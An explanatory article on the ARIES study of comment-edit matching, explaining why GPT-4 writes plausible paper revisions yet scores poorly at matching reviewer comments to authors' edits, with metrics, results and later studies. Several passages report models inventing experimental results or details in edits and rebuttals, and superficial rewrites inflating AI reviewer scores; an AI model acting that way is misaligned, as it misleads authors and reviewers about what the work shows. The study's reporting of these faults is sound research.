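# Why language models can write a plausible revision yet fail to match revisions to the feedback they answer

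## The two tasks: writing a revision and recognising one

A language model can use a reader's comment on a draft in two ways. It can write a change to the draft that answers the comment, or it can try to identify which of the author's actual changes answer it. *ARIES* (D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues, 2023) studies both tasks using computer science papers, their reviews and the versions their authors uploaded afterwards. The material came from OpenReview, a website where many conferences in the field publish their reviews.

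A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To compose an answer, it predicts a token, adds it to the text so far and predicts again. Further training gets it to follow instructions, so the same model can write or judge depending on the prompt, the text that a user supplies. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, did both in the ARIES study. For the writing task, the researchers gave it a paper and one reviewer's comment, and asked for a reply to the reviewer, an edit and the place where the edit should go. For the simplest version of the judging task, they gave it a comment and a newly added paragraph, and asked for a yes or no answer on whether the authors had probably added the paragraph to address that comment.

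### Comments, edits and diffs

A comment is a piece of feedback that states or implies a request for a change. The annotators who extracted comments from reviews for D'Arcy and colleagues' study kept a doubtful remark, as a rule of thumb, if they could imagine rewriting it as an item on a to-do list. That rule excludes praise, summary, and complaints as broad as "Lacks novelty", which no edit could settle.

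Reviewers make some requests more openly than others. "It is unfortunate that you didn't do experiments on imagenet" sounds like a complaint, but the researchers count it as direct because it names the experiments to run (ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled photographs). "Only one dataset was used" is indirect because it is phrased as a statement of fact. To recognise it as a request for more datasets, a reader has to know that scientists regard a single dataset as weak evidence.

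An edit is a passage changed, added or deleted between two versions of a text. In ARIES the passage is always a paragraph. Software pairs each new paragraph with the old one it most resembles, judging by shared pairs of adjacent words. If no old paragraph is similar enough, the new one counts as an addition, and an old paragraph left without a partner counts as a deletion. One decision by an author can therefore produce several edits, as adding an experiment may well change the abstract, the methods and the results.

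A diff is a display of two versions in which marks show the added and deleted text. The ARIES diffs put additions between square brackets with plus signs and deletions between square brackets with minus signs, like this:

> We evaluate on a [-small-] [+large+] synthetic dataset of hospital patients.

The authors changed one word here. The phrase "synthetic dataset" was already in the paper before review, so anyone judging the edit has to distinguish the new word from the old ones.

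### What goes in and what comes out

In edit generation, a model receives a comment and the original paper, and must write new text that addresses the comment and fits the rest of the paper. In comment-edit alignment, or matching, the model receives comments and a list of edits, each with its old and new text, and must decide for every pair whether the edit answers the comment. Five comments on a paper with twenty edits require a hundred decisions. A researcher can give the model one pair at a time, or provide the whole diff with all the comments and ask for a list of matches.

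D'Arcy and colleagues introduce the tasks with a reviewer who wants to see a more realistic dataset and writes, "The evaluation is only on a synthetic dataset". Suppose that the paper predicts how long patients stay in hospital, and that its authors tested their method on invented patients. They could reasonably answer in any of these ways:

- They run a new experiment. "[+We also test the method on two years of admission records from a public hospital.+]"
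- They explain that no realistic data are available. "[+Hospitals in this country may not release patient records, and we know of no public collection.+]"
- They defend the dataset they have. "[+The ages, diagnoses and lengths of stay of our synthetic patients follow national statistics closely.+]"

Each of these edits answers the comment, although only the new experiment gives the reviewer what the comment asked for. The edit above that enlarged the small synthetic dataset does not answer it, because the added patients are also invented, even though the edit is about the same dataset and contains the reviewer's phrase. A correct matcher would pair the comment with the new experiment, the explanation and the defence, but not with the larger dataset. It cannot do this by looking for shared words, since neither the new experiment nor the explanation contains the word "synthetic".

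In edit generation, the model sees the comment and the paper but none of these edits, and any of the three answers might do. It also lacks information the authors have, such as whether a hospital would share its records and what the experiment would show. The researchers therefore told GPT-4 to use placeholders or reasonable guesses for such information. In one example from the conference version of *ARIES* (D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues, 2024), a reviewer asked about run times, and the generated edit reported average training times of "YY, ZZ, AA, and BB seconds".

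A comment may have several matching edits or none. Of the 196 comments the researchers labelled by hand, 85 had at least one matching edit in the text, with an average of 2.1 edits each. For another 28% of comments, the authors replied to the reviewer on the website and left the paper unchanged. For 7%, they changed the paper in a way the software could not detect, such as redrawing a figure. They did not address the remaining 22%. All of these comments stayed in the test, so for more than half of them the right answer is that none of the listed edits match. More rarely, one edit answers several comments.

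An expert produced the labels by reading both versions of each paper and the authors' replies to the reviewers, then marking the edits the authors made in response to each comment. A computer can grade matching against these labels, but not edit generation, because a good edit may look nothing like the one the authors chose. D'Arcy and colleagues did not try to grade the generated edits for correctness. They thought this would be hard to do fairly, because the model may lack information the authors have, such as lab notes and raw data, and hard to do accurately, because a judge would need deep expertise in each paper.

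The answer key records why the authors made an edit, so matching means identifying the comment that prompted it. Verification is a separate task, which means judging whether a revision resolves a comment. The two usually give the same answer, but authors can make an edit because of a comment without resolving the reviewer's concern, and they can fix a problem for their own reasons before they have read the review.

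### Measuring matches

For example, pairing one comment with each of ten edits gives ten pairs. Three of the edits answer the comment, so the base rate, the share of pairs that truly match, is 30%. A model classifies four pairs as matches, and two of those four are correct.

Precision is the share of the model's claimed matches that are right, so 2 out of 4, or 50%. Recall is the share of the true matches that the model finds, 2 out of 3, or 67%. A model can buy either one at the expense of the other, by saying yes only when the case is obvious or by saying yes to nearly everything, and for this reason researchers usually report a figure that combines them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which Cafiero (2026), in *Precision, recall, F1*, writes as

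F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall).

The model in the example has an F1 of 57%. Doubling the number of correct matches and dividing by the sum of claimed and true matches gives the same result, 4 / (4 + 3). When precision and recall are far apart, F1 is close to the lower of the two, according to Google's machine-learning course.

Plain accuracy, the share of all ten decisions that are right, would be simpler. Two crude strategies show what is wrong with it.

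| | Claimed matches | Correct matches | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 4 | 2 | 70% | 50% | 67% | 57% |
| No to every pair | 0 | 0 | 70% | undefined | 0% | 0% |
| Yes to every pair | 10 | 3 | 30% | 30% | 100% | 46% |

The model is no more accurate than a program that answers no to every pair, but it has a higher F1 because the program finds no matches. As the last row shows, answering yes to every pair gives a precision equal to the base rate, so an F1 score means little unless the base rate is known. At a base rate of 30%, answering yes every time still gives a respectable-looking F1. In the ARIES test data, where only 1.7% of pairs match, it would give an F1 of about 3%, while answering no every time would be right more than 98% of the time.

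Results from more than one paper can be combined as macro-F1 or micro-F1. Suppose the same model is tested on a second paper with forty pairs, two of them true matches. It labels eight pairs as matches and gets one right, for an F1 of 20%. Macro-F1 averages over groups, so if each paper is a group, it is the mean of 57% and 20%, or about 39%. Micro-F1 pools all fifty pairs. The model has labelled twelve as matches and found three of the five true ones, for a score of about 35%. A paper with many wrong guesses can lower micro-F1 more than macro-F1, which gives each paper the same weight however many pairs it has.

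### The puzzle

In their conclusion, D'Arcy and colleagues remark on how badly all the models did at matching, even GPT-4, which can generate plausible edits. They note that its edits can be very different from the ones authors make. They suggest that its failure to recognise many of the real comment-edit pairs may point to gaps in its reasoning, and they leave the question to future work.

This is surprising because people often expect recognising an answer to be easier than producing one. Jason Wei (2025) gives the example of Sudoku in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A puzzle takes a long time to solve because the solver has to try many candidates against the rules, but checking a finished grid is trivial. Computer science has a related formal question, P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most researchers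 think the answer is no, although nobody has proved it, as Maier (2026) notes in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*.

Memory seems to work in a similar way, since many people who cannot recall a name can pick it out of a list. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) extends the comparison to language models, for which judging whether Paris is the capital of France may be easier than naming the capital. One reason the paper gives is that a judging model usually has to choose between two short answers, while a writing model has to choose one token after another from its whole vocabulary, and the difficulty compounds at each step. A difference between the two abilities is usually called the generation-verification gap, and the paper uses the term for cases in which models verify better than they generate.

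Given all this, we might expect GPT-4 to do better at matching than at writing. Also, a model that can write a sensible answer to "only on a synthetic dataset" has presumably registered, in some form, what the reviewer wanted, so it seems odd that it would fail to recognise the same answer in someone else's words.

Wei lists several exceptions to this expectation. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier, most plainly when a competition problem comes with an answer key. Matching comments to edits seems closer to fact-checking an essay than to checking a Sudoku, since no fixed rule defines what counts as answering a reviewer. The expert who labelled the ARIES comments had something like an answer key, because the authors'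 replies often say where in the paper they made a change. The models didn't have those replies, but neither did the human expert whom the researchers tested on the same task for comparison.

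## How well models match reviewers' comments to edits in papers

On the full ARIES test, the human expert scored a micro-F1 of 70.7 out of 100, and the best model, GPT-4, scored 27.0. D'Arcy and colleagues also tested a word-matching formula and several smaller models, most of which they trained for the task, and all scored lower than GPT-4. The test is small and the scores date from 2023, so how much we can conclude from them depends a good deal on how the researchers built the test.

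### Drafts, edits and comments

For the original version of each paper, the researchers took the last PDF that its authors had put on OpenReview before any reviews came in, and for the revision they took the newest one. They dropped papers with no new version after the reviews, which left 6,501.

The software that paired old paragraphs with new ones went mainly by shared wording, but it also favoured pairs that kept the order of the paper:

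similarity = share of adjacent word pairs in common − (distance from the expected place ÷ number of old paragraphs)

The expected place is just after the old paragraph that matched the previous new one. Suppose a paper has 50 paragraphs and the software has just matched old paragraph 10. The candidates for the next new paragraph are old paragraph 11, with 30% overlap, and old paragraph 31, with 55%. Paragraph 31 is 20 places past the expected place, so it loses 20/50, or 40 points, and its score falls to 15%. The software picks paragraph 11. If no candidate scores above 10%, it treats the new paragraph as an addition.

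In an average revision, authors leave 40% of the paragraphs alone. They change fewer than ten tokens in 14%, usually to fix typos or grammar, and make larger changes to another 14%. They delete 8% and write 23% from scratch. A model therefore has to find the edits that answer a comment among many unrelated ones, including edits that respond to other reviewers.

Two annotators found the 196 comments by marking passages in 42 reviews. When both read the same ten reviews, 88% of their passages overlapped, but only 65% of the tokens did, because they included different amounts of surrounding text. Some comments make no sense alone, such as "ImageNet baseline" in a numbered list of things a paper lacks. In those cases (9% of the total), the annotators kept the sentence that introduces the list.

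In 42% of comments, the largest group, reviewers asked the authors to explain something about their method or findings. In another 14%, they asked for a comparison with earlier work. Authors revised the paper in response to 39% of the requests for explanation and 32% of the requests for comparison, but 67% of the requests to discuss a related paper, a figure based on only about a dozen comments. D'Arcy and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort that new experiments require.

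The expert who then linked the comments to edits was one of the study's authors. A second annotator did the same for 25 comments, and the two reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.8. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Correcting for chance matters here because nearly every pair is a non-match. Two annotators who each ticked 1.7% of the pairs at random would agree on about 97% of them, but their kappa would be zero. A kappa of 0.8 is high, though it is based on only 25 comments.

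The 85 comments with matching edits have an average of 2.1 edits each, so the answer key contains about 180 true pairs. These are 1.7% of the pairs to judge, which total roughly 10,500.

### Training labels from authors' quotations

Labelling by hand took about half an hour per review, and the collection held some 24,000 reviews. To get enough examples to train the smaller models, the researchers used replies to reviews, in which authors often copy a reviewer's sentence and write their answer underneath. An author might quote "The evaluation is only on a synthetic dataset" and add, "We now also test the method on two years of admission records." If a paragraph in the revised paper says much the same thing as the author's answer, it is probably the edit that addresses the comment.

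The software searched the replies for lines that nearly repeated at least 40 characters of a review. It then compared the text under each quotation with the edits in the paper, and linked the quoted comment to an edit if at least 25% of the adjacent word pairs overlapped. This gave 3,892 labelled comments from 1,678 papers. The researchers checked 50 of the links, and 46 were right.

However, the procedure recovered only 2% of the true matches in the hand-labelled papers, because it works only when an author both quotes the reviewer and reuses the wording of the reply in the paper. An unlabelled edit may well be a true match that the software missed, so the researchers could not use unlabelled edits from the same paper as examples of wrong answers. Instead, they used 20 edits from other papers for each comment.

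That probably made the training too easy, because an edit from another paper is usually about another subject and a model can reject it on topic alone. In the test, every candidate comes from the paper the reviewer was discussing. The automatic examples also add more text, 158 tokens on average compared with 89 for the hand-labelled ones, although D'Arcy and colleagues found the two sets similar in most other respects.

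### From counting words to reading the whole diff

The simplest matcher, BM25, is a formula that search engines have long used to rank documents. It adds points for each word of the comment that also appears in the revised paragraph. Rare words add more points than common ones, each repetition adds less than the one before, and the formula lowers the score of long paragraphs. Its input doesn't include the marks that show what changed. In the hospital example, it would give a high score to the paragraph about a larger "synthetic dataset" and almost nothing to the new experiment, even though the experiment is the edit that answers the reviewer.

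A bi-encoder gets away from exact words. A neural network converts the comment into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and converts each edit into another. Texts with related meanings should get similar lists, and the program measures how similar they are. During training, the network processes a comment with one right edit and one wrong edit, and incurs a penalty:

penalty = max(0, similarity to wrong edit − similarity to right edit + 0.5)

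If the right edit has a similarity of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4, the penalty is 0.3. Training adjusts the network to shrink the penalty, which reaches zero once the right edit's similarity is 0.5 higher than the wrong one's. The researchers used two networks of this type, DeBERTa (a general language model) and SPECTER2 (a model for scientific documents). The method takes little compute because the network processes each text only once, but it has to condense an edit without any information about the comment.

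A cross-encoder takes the comment and one edit together as one input and scores the pair. It can relate particular words in the comment to particular words in the edit, but it needs a separate run for every pair. The researchers trained DeBERTa and LinkBERT to work this way, and they prompted GPT-4 to do so without training. For every matcher that gives a score, they chose the cutoff for a match that produced the best micro-F1 on a separate set of papers.

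GPT-4 also did the task in one pass, with all the comments and the whole diff in its input. This takes far fewer requests, and the model can compare the edits with each other.

### How the researchers prompted GPT-4

For single pairs, they wrote two versions of the yes-or-no prompt. One had only the question. The other first showed GPT-4 two solved cases, one with the answer "no" and one with the answer "yes". They call this "1-shot" because there is one example of each answer. In early trials, GPT-4 did better when the "no" example came first. The researchers suspected that the model tended to alternate its answers, so that ending the examples on "yes" would make it more likely to answer "no", which was right for most pairs.

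The prompt for the whole diff listed the comments, each with an identifier, and then the paper paragraph by paragraph, including unchanged paragraphs for context. It gave section names, marked additions and deletions, and put an identifier under each paragraph. The researchers told GPT-4 that a comment could have several edits or none, and that some edits might not answer any comment. They asked it to list the edit identifiers for each comment and left room for notes, but the notes were of little use, with remarks such as "this comment was not addressed by the edits".

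Many papers were too long for the model, so the researchers split them into two or three parts and merged the answers. To save money, they also used BM25 to filter out unlikely candidates before running GPT-4. They had set this filter to keep more than 90% of the true matches in their development papers, so it may have removed a few matches that GPT-4 would have found, but it can't explain most of the matches GPT-4 missed.

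None of these prompts had GPT-4 reason in writing before it answered. The prompts for pairs asked for a single word, and the prompt for the whole diff put the notes after the list of edits.

### The scores

The table gives micro-F1 scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The researchers estimated the intervals by drawing 10,000 random samples from the test results, allowing repeats, and calculating the score for each.

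| Matcher | All edits | Added paragraphs only |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing at the base rate | 1.6 (0.8–2.7) | 5.5 (3.9–7.9) |
| BM25, searching with the comment | 11.3 (6.7–17.1) | 13.3 (4.7–30.0) |
| BM25, searching with an edit by GPT-4 | 8.3 (5.2–10.8) | 14.7 (5.1–23.6) |
| SPECTER2 bi-encoder, untrained for the task | 10.3 (6.6–14.7) | 14.0 (7.6–22.4) |
| SPECTER2 bi-encoder, trained | 21.5 (16.0–27.4) | 19.6 (12.8–27.0) |
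| DeBERTa bi-encoder | 10.8 (6.0–18.3) | 3.1 (0.0–8.6) |
| DeBERTa cross-encoder | 10.0 (6.8–13.5) | 8.5 (5.2–12.5) |
| LinkBERT cross-encoder | 14.4 (9.2–20.6) | 2.8 (0.5–8.4) |
| GPT-4, one pair at a time, no examples | not run | 38.7 (27.8–51.9) |
| GPT-4, one pair at a time, with examples | not run | 42.1 (31.5–54.2) |
| GPT-4, whole diff | 27.0 (18.2–39.4) | 36.2 (22.0–53.4) |
| Human expert | 70.7 (54.9–81.0) | 70.6 (52.0–83.4) |

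The gap between GPT-4 and the expert on all edits is too large for sampling error to explain, since the top of GPT-4's interval is well below the bottom of the expert's. GPT-4's lead over the trained SPECTER2 model is much less certain. The intervals also don't account for the possibility that another expert might have scored higher or lower.

On the whole diff, GPT-4 had a precision of 24.2% and a recall of 30.4%. There were about 180 true pairs, so GPT-4 claimed about 225 matches and got about 55 right. The expert had a precision of 65.6% and a recall of 76.8%, or about 137 correct matches out of 210. GPT-4 therefore claimed about as many matches as the expert, but mostly picked the wrong edits. The expert, who didn't have the authors' replies, was also wrong about a third of the time, and probably no one could score 100 from the diff alone.

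Using the automatic labels in training raised SPECTER2's score from 10.3 to 21.5. The cross-encoders gained much less than one might expect from reading the comment and edit together. DeBERTa, used as a cross-encoder, accepted 17% of the test pairs, though only 1.7% were true matches. D'Arcy and colleagues explain that its scores lie close together, so a cutoff chosen on one set of papers can fail badly on another. Training on wrong answers that were easy to rule out may also have contributed.

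GPT-4 judged pairs one at a time only where the edit was a whole new paragraph, because doing so for every pair in the test would have taken thousands of requests, which the budget didn't cover. New paragraphs made up 64% of the edits that answered a comment. They are also an easier case, because the model doesn't have to separate new text from old. True matches make up a larger share of the pairs in this subset, which by itself raises F1, as the score for random guessing suggests. The fair comparison for the 42.1 is therefore the expert's 70.6 on the same subset, since comparing it with the 27.0 for all edits would make judging pairs one at a time look better than it is.

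On added paragraphs, where the two methods can be compared, GPT-4 did slightly better with single pairs than with the whole diff, but the intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be reversed. *ABCD-LINK* (Basch, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2025) tested a related task, linking sentences in a review to the sentences in the paper that they discuss. It found that GPT-4o and two smaller models all did better when they judged the candidates for a review sentence together than one by one. Those lists had at most 20 candidates, though, while GPT-4 in the ARIES test had to handle every comment and a large part of a paper at once. Judging edits side by side may well help as long as there are not too many of them.

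The second BM25 row comes closest to testing the puzzle, because it shows whether GPT-4's plausible answer to a comment helps to find the real one. D'Arcy and colleagues ran BM25 again with GPT-4's edits as the search text instead of the reviewer's comments. A generated paragraph about a new experiment on hospital records could share words such as "admission" and "hospital" with the authors' paragraph, even if the reviewer used neither. Recall rose from 10.5% to 40.3%, but precision fell from 12.2% to 4.6%. Micro-F1 was slightly lower overall and slightly higher on added paragraphs, but both differences are too small to mean much. The test is crude, since two paragraphs can describe the same experiment in different terms, but it gives no sign that writing an answer first makes the authors' answer easier to find.

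The smaller models did worse still when they had to predict which paragraph of the original paper the authors would change, without seeing the edits. The best micro-F1 was 6.1, and the researchers left out GPT-4 because of the cost. One reason for the low scores is that authors can often address a comment in several places, but only the place they chose counts as correct. *ReGround* (Basch, Qu and Gurevych, 2026) tested models on a similar task, finding the passages of the original paper that authors cite in their replies. The best model placed only about 21% of them among its first ten suggestions.

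### Re3, a wider record of revision

ARIES has labels only for edits that answer one of the 196 comments. *Re3* (Ruan, Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2024) aims to record the whole process, from review to revision to reply. Its annotators labelled all 11,648 sentence-level edits in 314 revised papers with what the author did and why. About 36% of the edits improved grammar or clarity, and 45% changed facts or evidence. A matcher can usually rule out a grammar correction, but new evidence could plausibly answer many kinds of comments.

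For 42 of the papers, the annotators also picked out 560 requests from the reviews and made 413 links between requests and edits. The researchers did not have the authors' replies, so the annotators wrote summaries of the changes instead and linked these to the edits. Linking requests to edits was one of the harder tasks. Two annotators both did it for eight papers, and their agreement was 0.68 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. The annotators agreed perfectly when they paired old sentences with their new versions, starting from suggestions by software.

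Ruan and colleagues also report that Llama 2, an open model from Meta, reached 97% accuracy on "revision alignment". In this task, the model had to decide whether two sentences were the old and new versions of the same sentence. It saw no reviewer's comment, so the task did not test comment-edit alignment. The researchers left matching edits to review requests for future work, so Re3 has no score to compare with those from ARIES.

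### An early version of GPT-4

ARIES appeared at ACL 2024, a computational linguistics conference, but its GPT-4 results come from gpt-4-0314, a version from March 2023. OpenAI had announced plans for a GPT-4 that would accept 32,000 tokens, but the researchers did not have access to it, so they had to split papers into parts. Later models can easily take in a whole paper, and many reason at length before they answer.

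Nobody appears to have published a rerun of ARIES with a model from 2025 or 2026, so there is no direct measure of how much of the gap remains. *Metag* (Sundar, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a new dataset on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first with a micro-F1 of 36. That score is nine points higher than GPT-4's on ARIES, but the two aren't directly comparable because Metag uses other papers, divides them into much smaller edits and gives the model the authors' reply along with the comment.

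## What models write when asked to make the revision

GPT-4's edits in the ARIES study were nearly always coherent and on topic. D'Arcy and colleagues compared them with the real edits for the 85 comments that had led to a change in the text. GPT-4 did what the reviewer asked more often than the papers' authors did, but it tended to repeat the reviewer's words and gave fewer technical details.

### The instructions and the judges

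The researchers asked GPT-4 to write both an edit and a reply to the reviewer. In early trials, it tended to address the reviewer in the paper itself, with phrases such as "as the reviewer suggests, we". The edits improved once it could address the reviewer in a separate reply.

They also told GPT-4 that the edit should make a future reviewer unlikely to raise the same point. This was easy because GPT-4 could use placeholders and guesses. An author who agrees to test a method on a second dataset has to run the experiment, while GPT-4 only had to write the sentence reporting it.

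Two of the study's authors, both with publications in computer science or machine learning, judged the edits. They divided the comments between them, but both judged the same ten to measure their agreement. They knew which edits were GPT-4's, because the researchers thought the difference in style would be impossible to hide. Knowing this probably matters little for judging whether an edit repeats the comment's wording, but it could matter more for deciding which of two edits is more thorough.

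The rubric had four factors. Compliance has three levels, and the others are yes-or-no questions.

| Factor | Comment | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance 1: the writer disputes the comment or says that nobody could act on it | "Can't we use, e.g., 5% of all nodes for training?" | Authors: "our split of 80% -10% -10% is a standard split" |
| Compliance 2: the writer meets the spirit of the comment but not the exact request | How does a setting in the "radius decay" affect performance? | Authors: a learnable radius classifies less well than the predefined decay |
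| Compliance 3: the writer does what the reviewer asked | The paper needs "significantly more details on the hardware" | GPT-4: "We conducted our experiments using NVIDIA Tesla V100 GPUs" |
| Promises: the writer puts off part of the answer | Would the method work for node classification (sorting the points of a network into classes)? | GPT-4: this is "left as an interesting direction for future work" |
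| Rewording: the writer reuses the comment's wording | Test "more natural perturbations, e.g. noisy input, blurring" | GPT-4: "more natural perturbations, such as noisy input, blurring" |
| Technical details: the writer includes specifics such as citations, formulas or results | Is "the full closed loop model" useful in practice? | Authors: they evaluate such a model and define its control parameters as a matrix of weights |

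A placeholder counted as a technical detail. So did an invented number, since the judges were not checking whether anything was true.

### GPT-4's edits beside the authors' edits

| | GPT-4 | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance (level 3) | 94% | 68% |
| Average compliance, from 1 to 3 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Rewords the comment | 48% | 4% |
| Includes technical details | 38% | 53% |
| Makes promises | 21% | 6% |

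The authors didn't fully comply in about a third of cases, and GPT-4 didn't in about one in seventeen. The real difference is probably larger, because the sample leaves out every comment that the authors answered only on the website, as authors often do when they disagree with a reviewer. GPT-4 couldn't do this because the prompt required an edit every time.

The two differ most in rewording. If there were no real difference, the probability of seeing one at least this large (the p-value) would be about one in a hundred billion. D'Arcy and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's edits often read like self-contained answers, while the authors worked theirs into the surrounding text. A reader who only wants to know how the authors dealt with a question might well prefer GPT-4's version, but someone trying to reproduce the work would get less from it.

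The figures for technical details are less certain, with a p-value of 0.06. Because a yes-or-no question doesn't distinguish an edit with one citation from an edit with a full derivation, the judges also recorded which of the two edits was more technical. They chose the authors' edit for 38% of comments and GPT-4's for 12%, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

GPT-4 referred to material elsewhere, such as an appendix, that it had not written. This is an odd fault in an edit meant to settle a reviewer's concern, and the compliance score doesn't necessarily reflect it.

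On the ten comments that both judges rated, their agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.6 for compliance to 1.0 for promises. Ten comments are too few to measure the ratings' reliability well.

The judges also decided which edit addressed each comment more thoroughly. They first assessed whether a perfect model could answer each comment using only the paper and general knowledge. They decided that about half of the comments needed something else, such as a new result.

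| | GPT-4 more thorough | Authors more thorough | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable from the paper | 31% | 19% | 50% |
| Needs other information | 19% | 40% | 42% |
| All comments | 25% | 29% | 46% |

GPT-4 seems to have had the advantage when the paper contained everything it needed. The authors had it otherwise, which makes sense because they could run the experiment or look in their notes. But the groups are small enough that these gaps could be due to chance. The percentages come to roughly 13 comments to 8 in GPT-4's favor in the first group, and 17 to 8 in the authors' favor in the second. Thoroughness also measured how fully the writer *tried* to answer the comment, so GPT-4 could get credit for results it had made up.

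### Using GPT-4's edits to search for the real ones

If GPT-4's edits were close to the authors' edits, they should make good search text for finding them. In the BM25 test, they did only about as well as the reviewer's comments. GPT-4's edits had a micro-F1 of 8.3, compared with 11.3 for the comments, and on added paragraphs they had 14.7, compared with 13.3. The intervals are wide enough that either search could be well ahead.

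The cutoffs also make the scores hard to compare. The precision and recall imply that BM25 accepted about 155 pairs when it searched with comments and nearly 1,600 (about 15% of all pairs) when it searched with GPT-4's edits. The second search found four times as many true matches but accepted ten times as many pairs. It still did better than chance, since it found 40% of the matches and accepting 15% of the pairs at random would find about 15%. Comparing the searches at an equal number of accepted pairs would show more clearly whether comments or edits are better for finding matches.

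The rubric suggests why searching with GPT-4's edits was not clearly better than searching with the comments. Nearly half of the edits reworded the comment, so searching with them partly repeated the search with the comment. In other cases, GPT-4 may have answered the comment differently from the authors. Suppose in the hospital example GPT-4 reported an experiment on insurance claims, while the authors explained that hospitals may not release their records. Both edits would be reasonable, but the words "insurance" and "claims" would lead BM25 away from the right paragraph.

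### What "plausible" covers

When D'Arcy and colleagues call GPT-4's edits plausible, they mean that the edits are coherent and on topic. The ratings also show that nearly all of the edits comply with the comment, but nobody judged whether they were correct. The hardware edit gets full marks for compliance even though GPT-4 was probably guessing. The paper presumably didn't name the processors, or the reviewer would have had no reason to ask.

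An edit can therefore count as plausible even if the authors could not honestly put it in their paper. The standard for matching is much stricter, since only the authors' own edits count as right.

### Revisions by newer models

The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes research on revising papers in response to reviews as underexplored and short of benchmarks. *Can AI Revise Research Papers with Human Review Feedback?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced one, ReviseBench, which tests whether models can update both a paper's text and its experiments.

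The best evidence that people like the results comes from *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system that changes only a paper's presentation. A program first searched for scoring criteria that predict how many citations a paper will get in its first year. One model then scored a paper on those criteria and gave feedback, another rewrote passages, and the system kept building on the highest-scoring version. The rewriting model (OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) had to specify each change as a passage to find and its replacement. This stopped it from drastically shortening the paper, as models tended to do when they rewrote the whole text. The software also blocked any change to tables.

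Readers who had or were working towards a machine-learning PhD compared 364 original papers with their revisions without knowing which was which. Three people read each pair. The majority preferred the revision in 287 cases (79%), and all three did in 174. This is stronger evidence of quality than the ARIES ratings, because the readers were blind and there were many more cases. But the feedback was based on general criteria rather than a reviewer's comments, so we can't tell whether the system, which couldn't run experiments, would have satisfied a reviewer who wanted a more realistic dataset.

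Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the rewriting left the science unchanged. In a pilot for *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), a study of programs that predict whether a conference will accept a paper, none of 28 whole-paper rewrites passed checks that the claims had stayed the same. Some changed hedges or qualifications about novelty, and others confused what the authors intended with what they had achieved. Edits to single paragraphs did much better, and one of the study's researchers, who judged a sample of 79 without seeing the automated verdicts, found them all valid.

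### Filling in what the model doesn't know

GPT-4's placeholders at least made it obvious that something was missing. *Paper2Rebuttal* (2026) reports that models trained on papers and their authors' replies often make up experimental results instead when they write replies to reviewers.

One remedy is to ask the author. Wu and colleagues report that Ruan and Gurevych (2026), in a study of "author-in-the-loop" response writing, got better replies when authors supplied information and could control the plan, and when the system used evaluations to refine its drafts. They also cite Khatri and Patwardhan (2026), who found that even minimal guidance from authors made replies more accurate and better at rebutting specific criticisms. In the hospital example, the author could add one line saying that the hospital has refused to share its records. That would rule out the invented experiment and point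 the model to an honest answer. These studies concern replies rather than edits to the paper, but the model lacks much the same information in both tasks.

The other remedy is to have the model make the revision. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, gave an AI agent the text, code and reviews of 30 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that had rejected 25 of them. The agent could change the code, run experiments and rewrite the paper. After each of five rounds, an AI reviewer read the new version afresh and wrote the feedback for the next round. The process took about nine hours and cost about $65 per paper.

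The agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing baselines or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself, such as a lack of novelty. The second figure is low partly because the researchers told the agent to keep the central contribution fixed and to record a concern as unresolved if meeting it would mean changing that contribution. Still, the agent's revisions are a large advance on "YY, ZZ, AA, and BB seconds", because the agent could measure the run times.

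Vats and colleagues used AI reviewers to score the revised papers. The average score from their own reviewer rose from 5.37 to 6.53, and the average from an independent one rose from 5.50 to 6.15. Both gains are somewhat exaggerated because they use the best-scoring version of each paper, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be high even if nothing has improved.

A higher score also doesn't prove that a revision answers the reviews. In *Review Arcade* (2026), superficial automated rewriting raised an AI reviewer's overall score for 36% of papers. *PaperAnchor* (2026) planted five wrong numbers in each paper, and more than 90% of AI reviews quoted at least one of them. Yet the scores from two of the three models fell by less than the usual difference between two reviews of the same unchanged paper.

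*LLM-REVal* (2025) is one of the few studies in which people checked the revisions. The researchers compared 22 papers with their revisions, which a language model had guided, to see whether the revisions addressed the issues raised in the original reviews. They describe the result as consistent with the AI reviewer's higher scores after revision. For example, GPT-5.5's average score for human-written papers rose from 4.99 to 5.29.

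### Whether GPT-4's habits persist

No study seems to have applied the ARIES rubric to a newer model, so it is unclear whether current models still reword comments or write empty promises. The evidence about compliance is better, and it suggests that recent GPT models yield to reviewers even more readily.

In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 77 paragraphs from 20 papers that predate ChatGPT. In one experiment, a model wrote a critical review of a paragraph and then revised the paragraph to address the review. The prompt ruled out new experiments and results. Another model compared each revision with the original and counted a claim as retracted if the revision said that the claim, as originally stated, did not hold or had not been shown.

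| Model | Claims retracted after one round of review | Claims retracted after one round of polishing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.8% | not run |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

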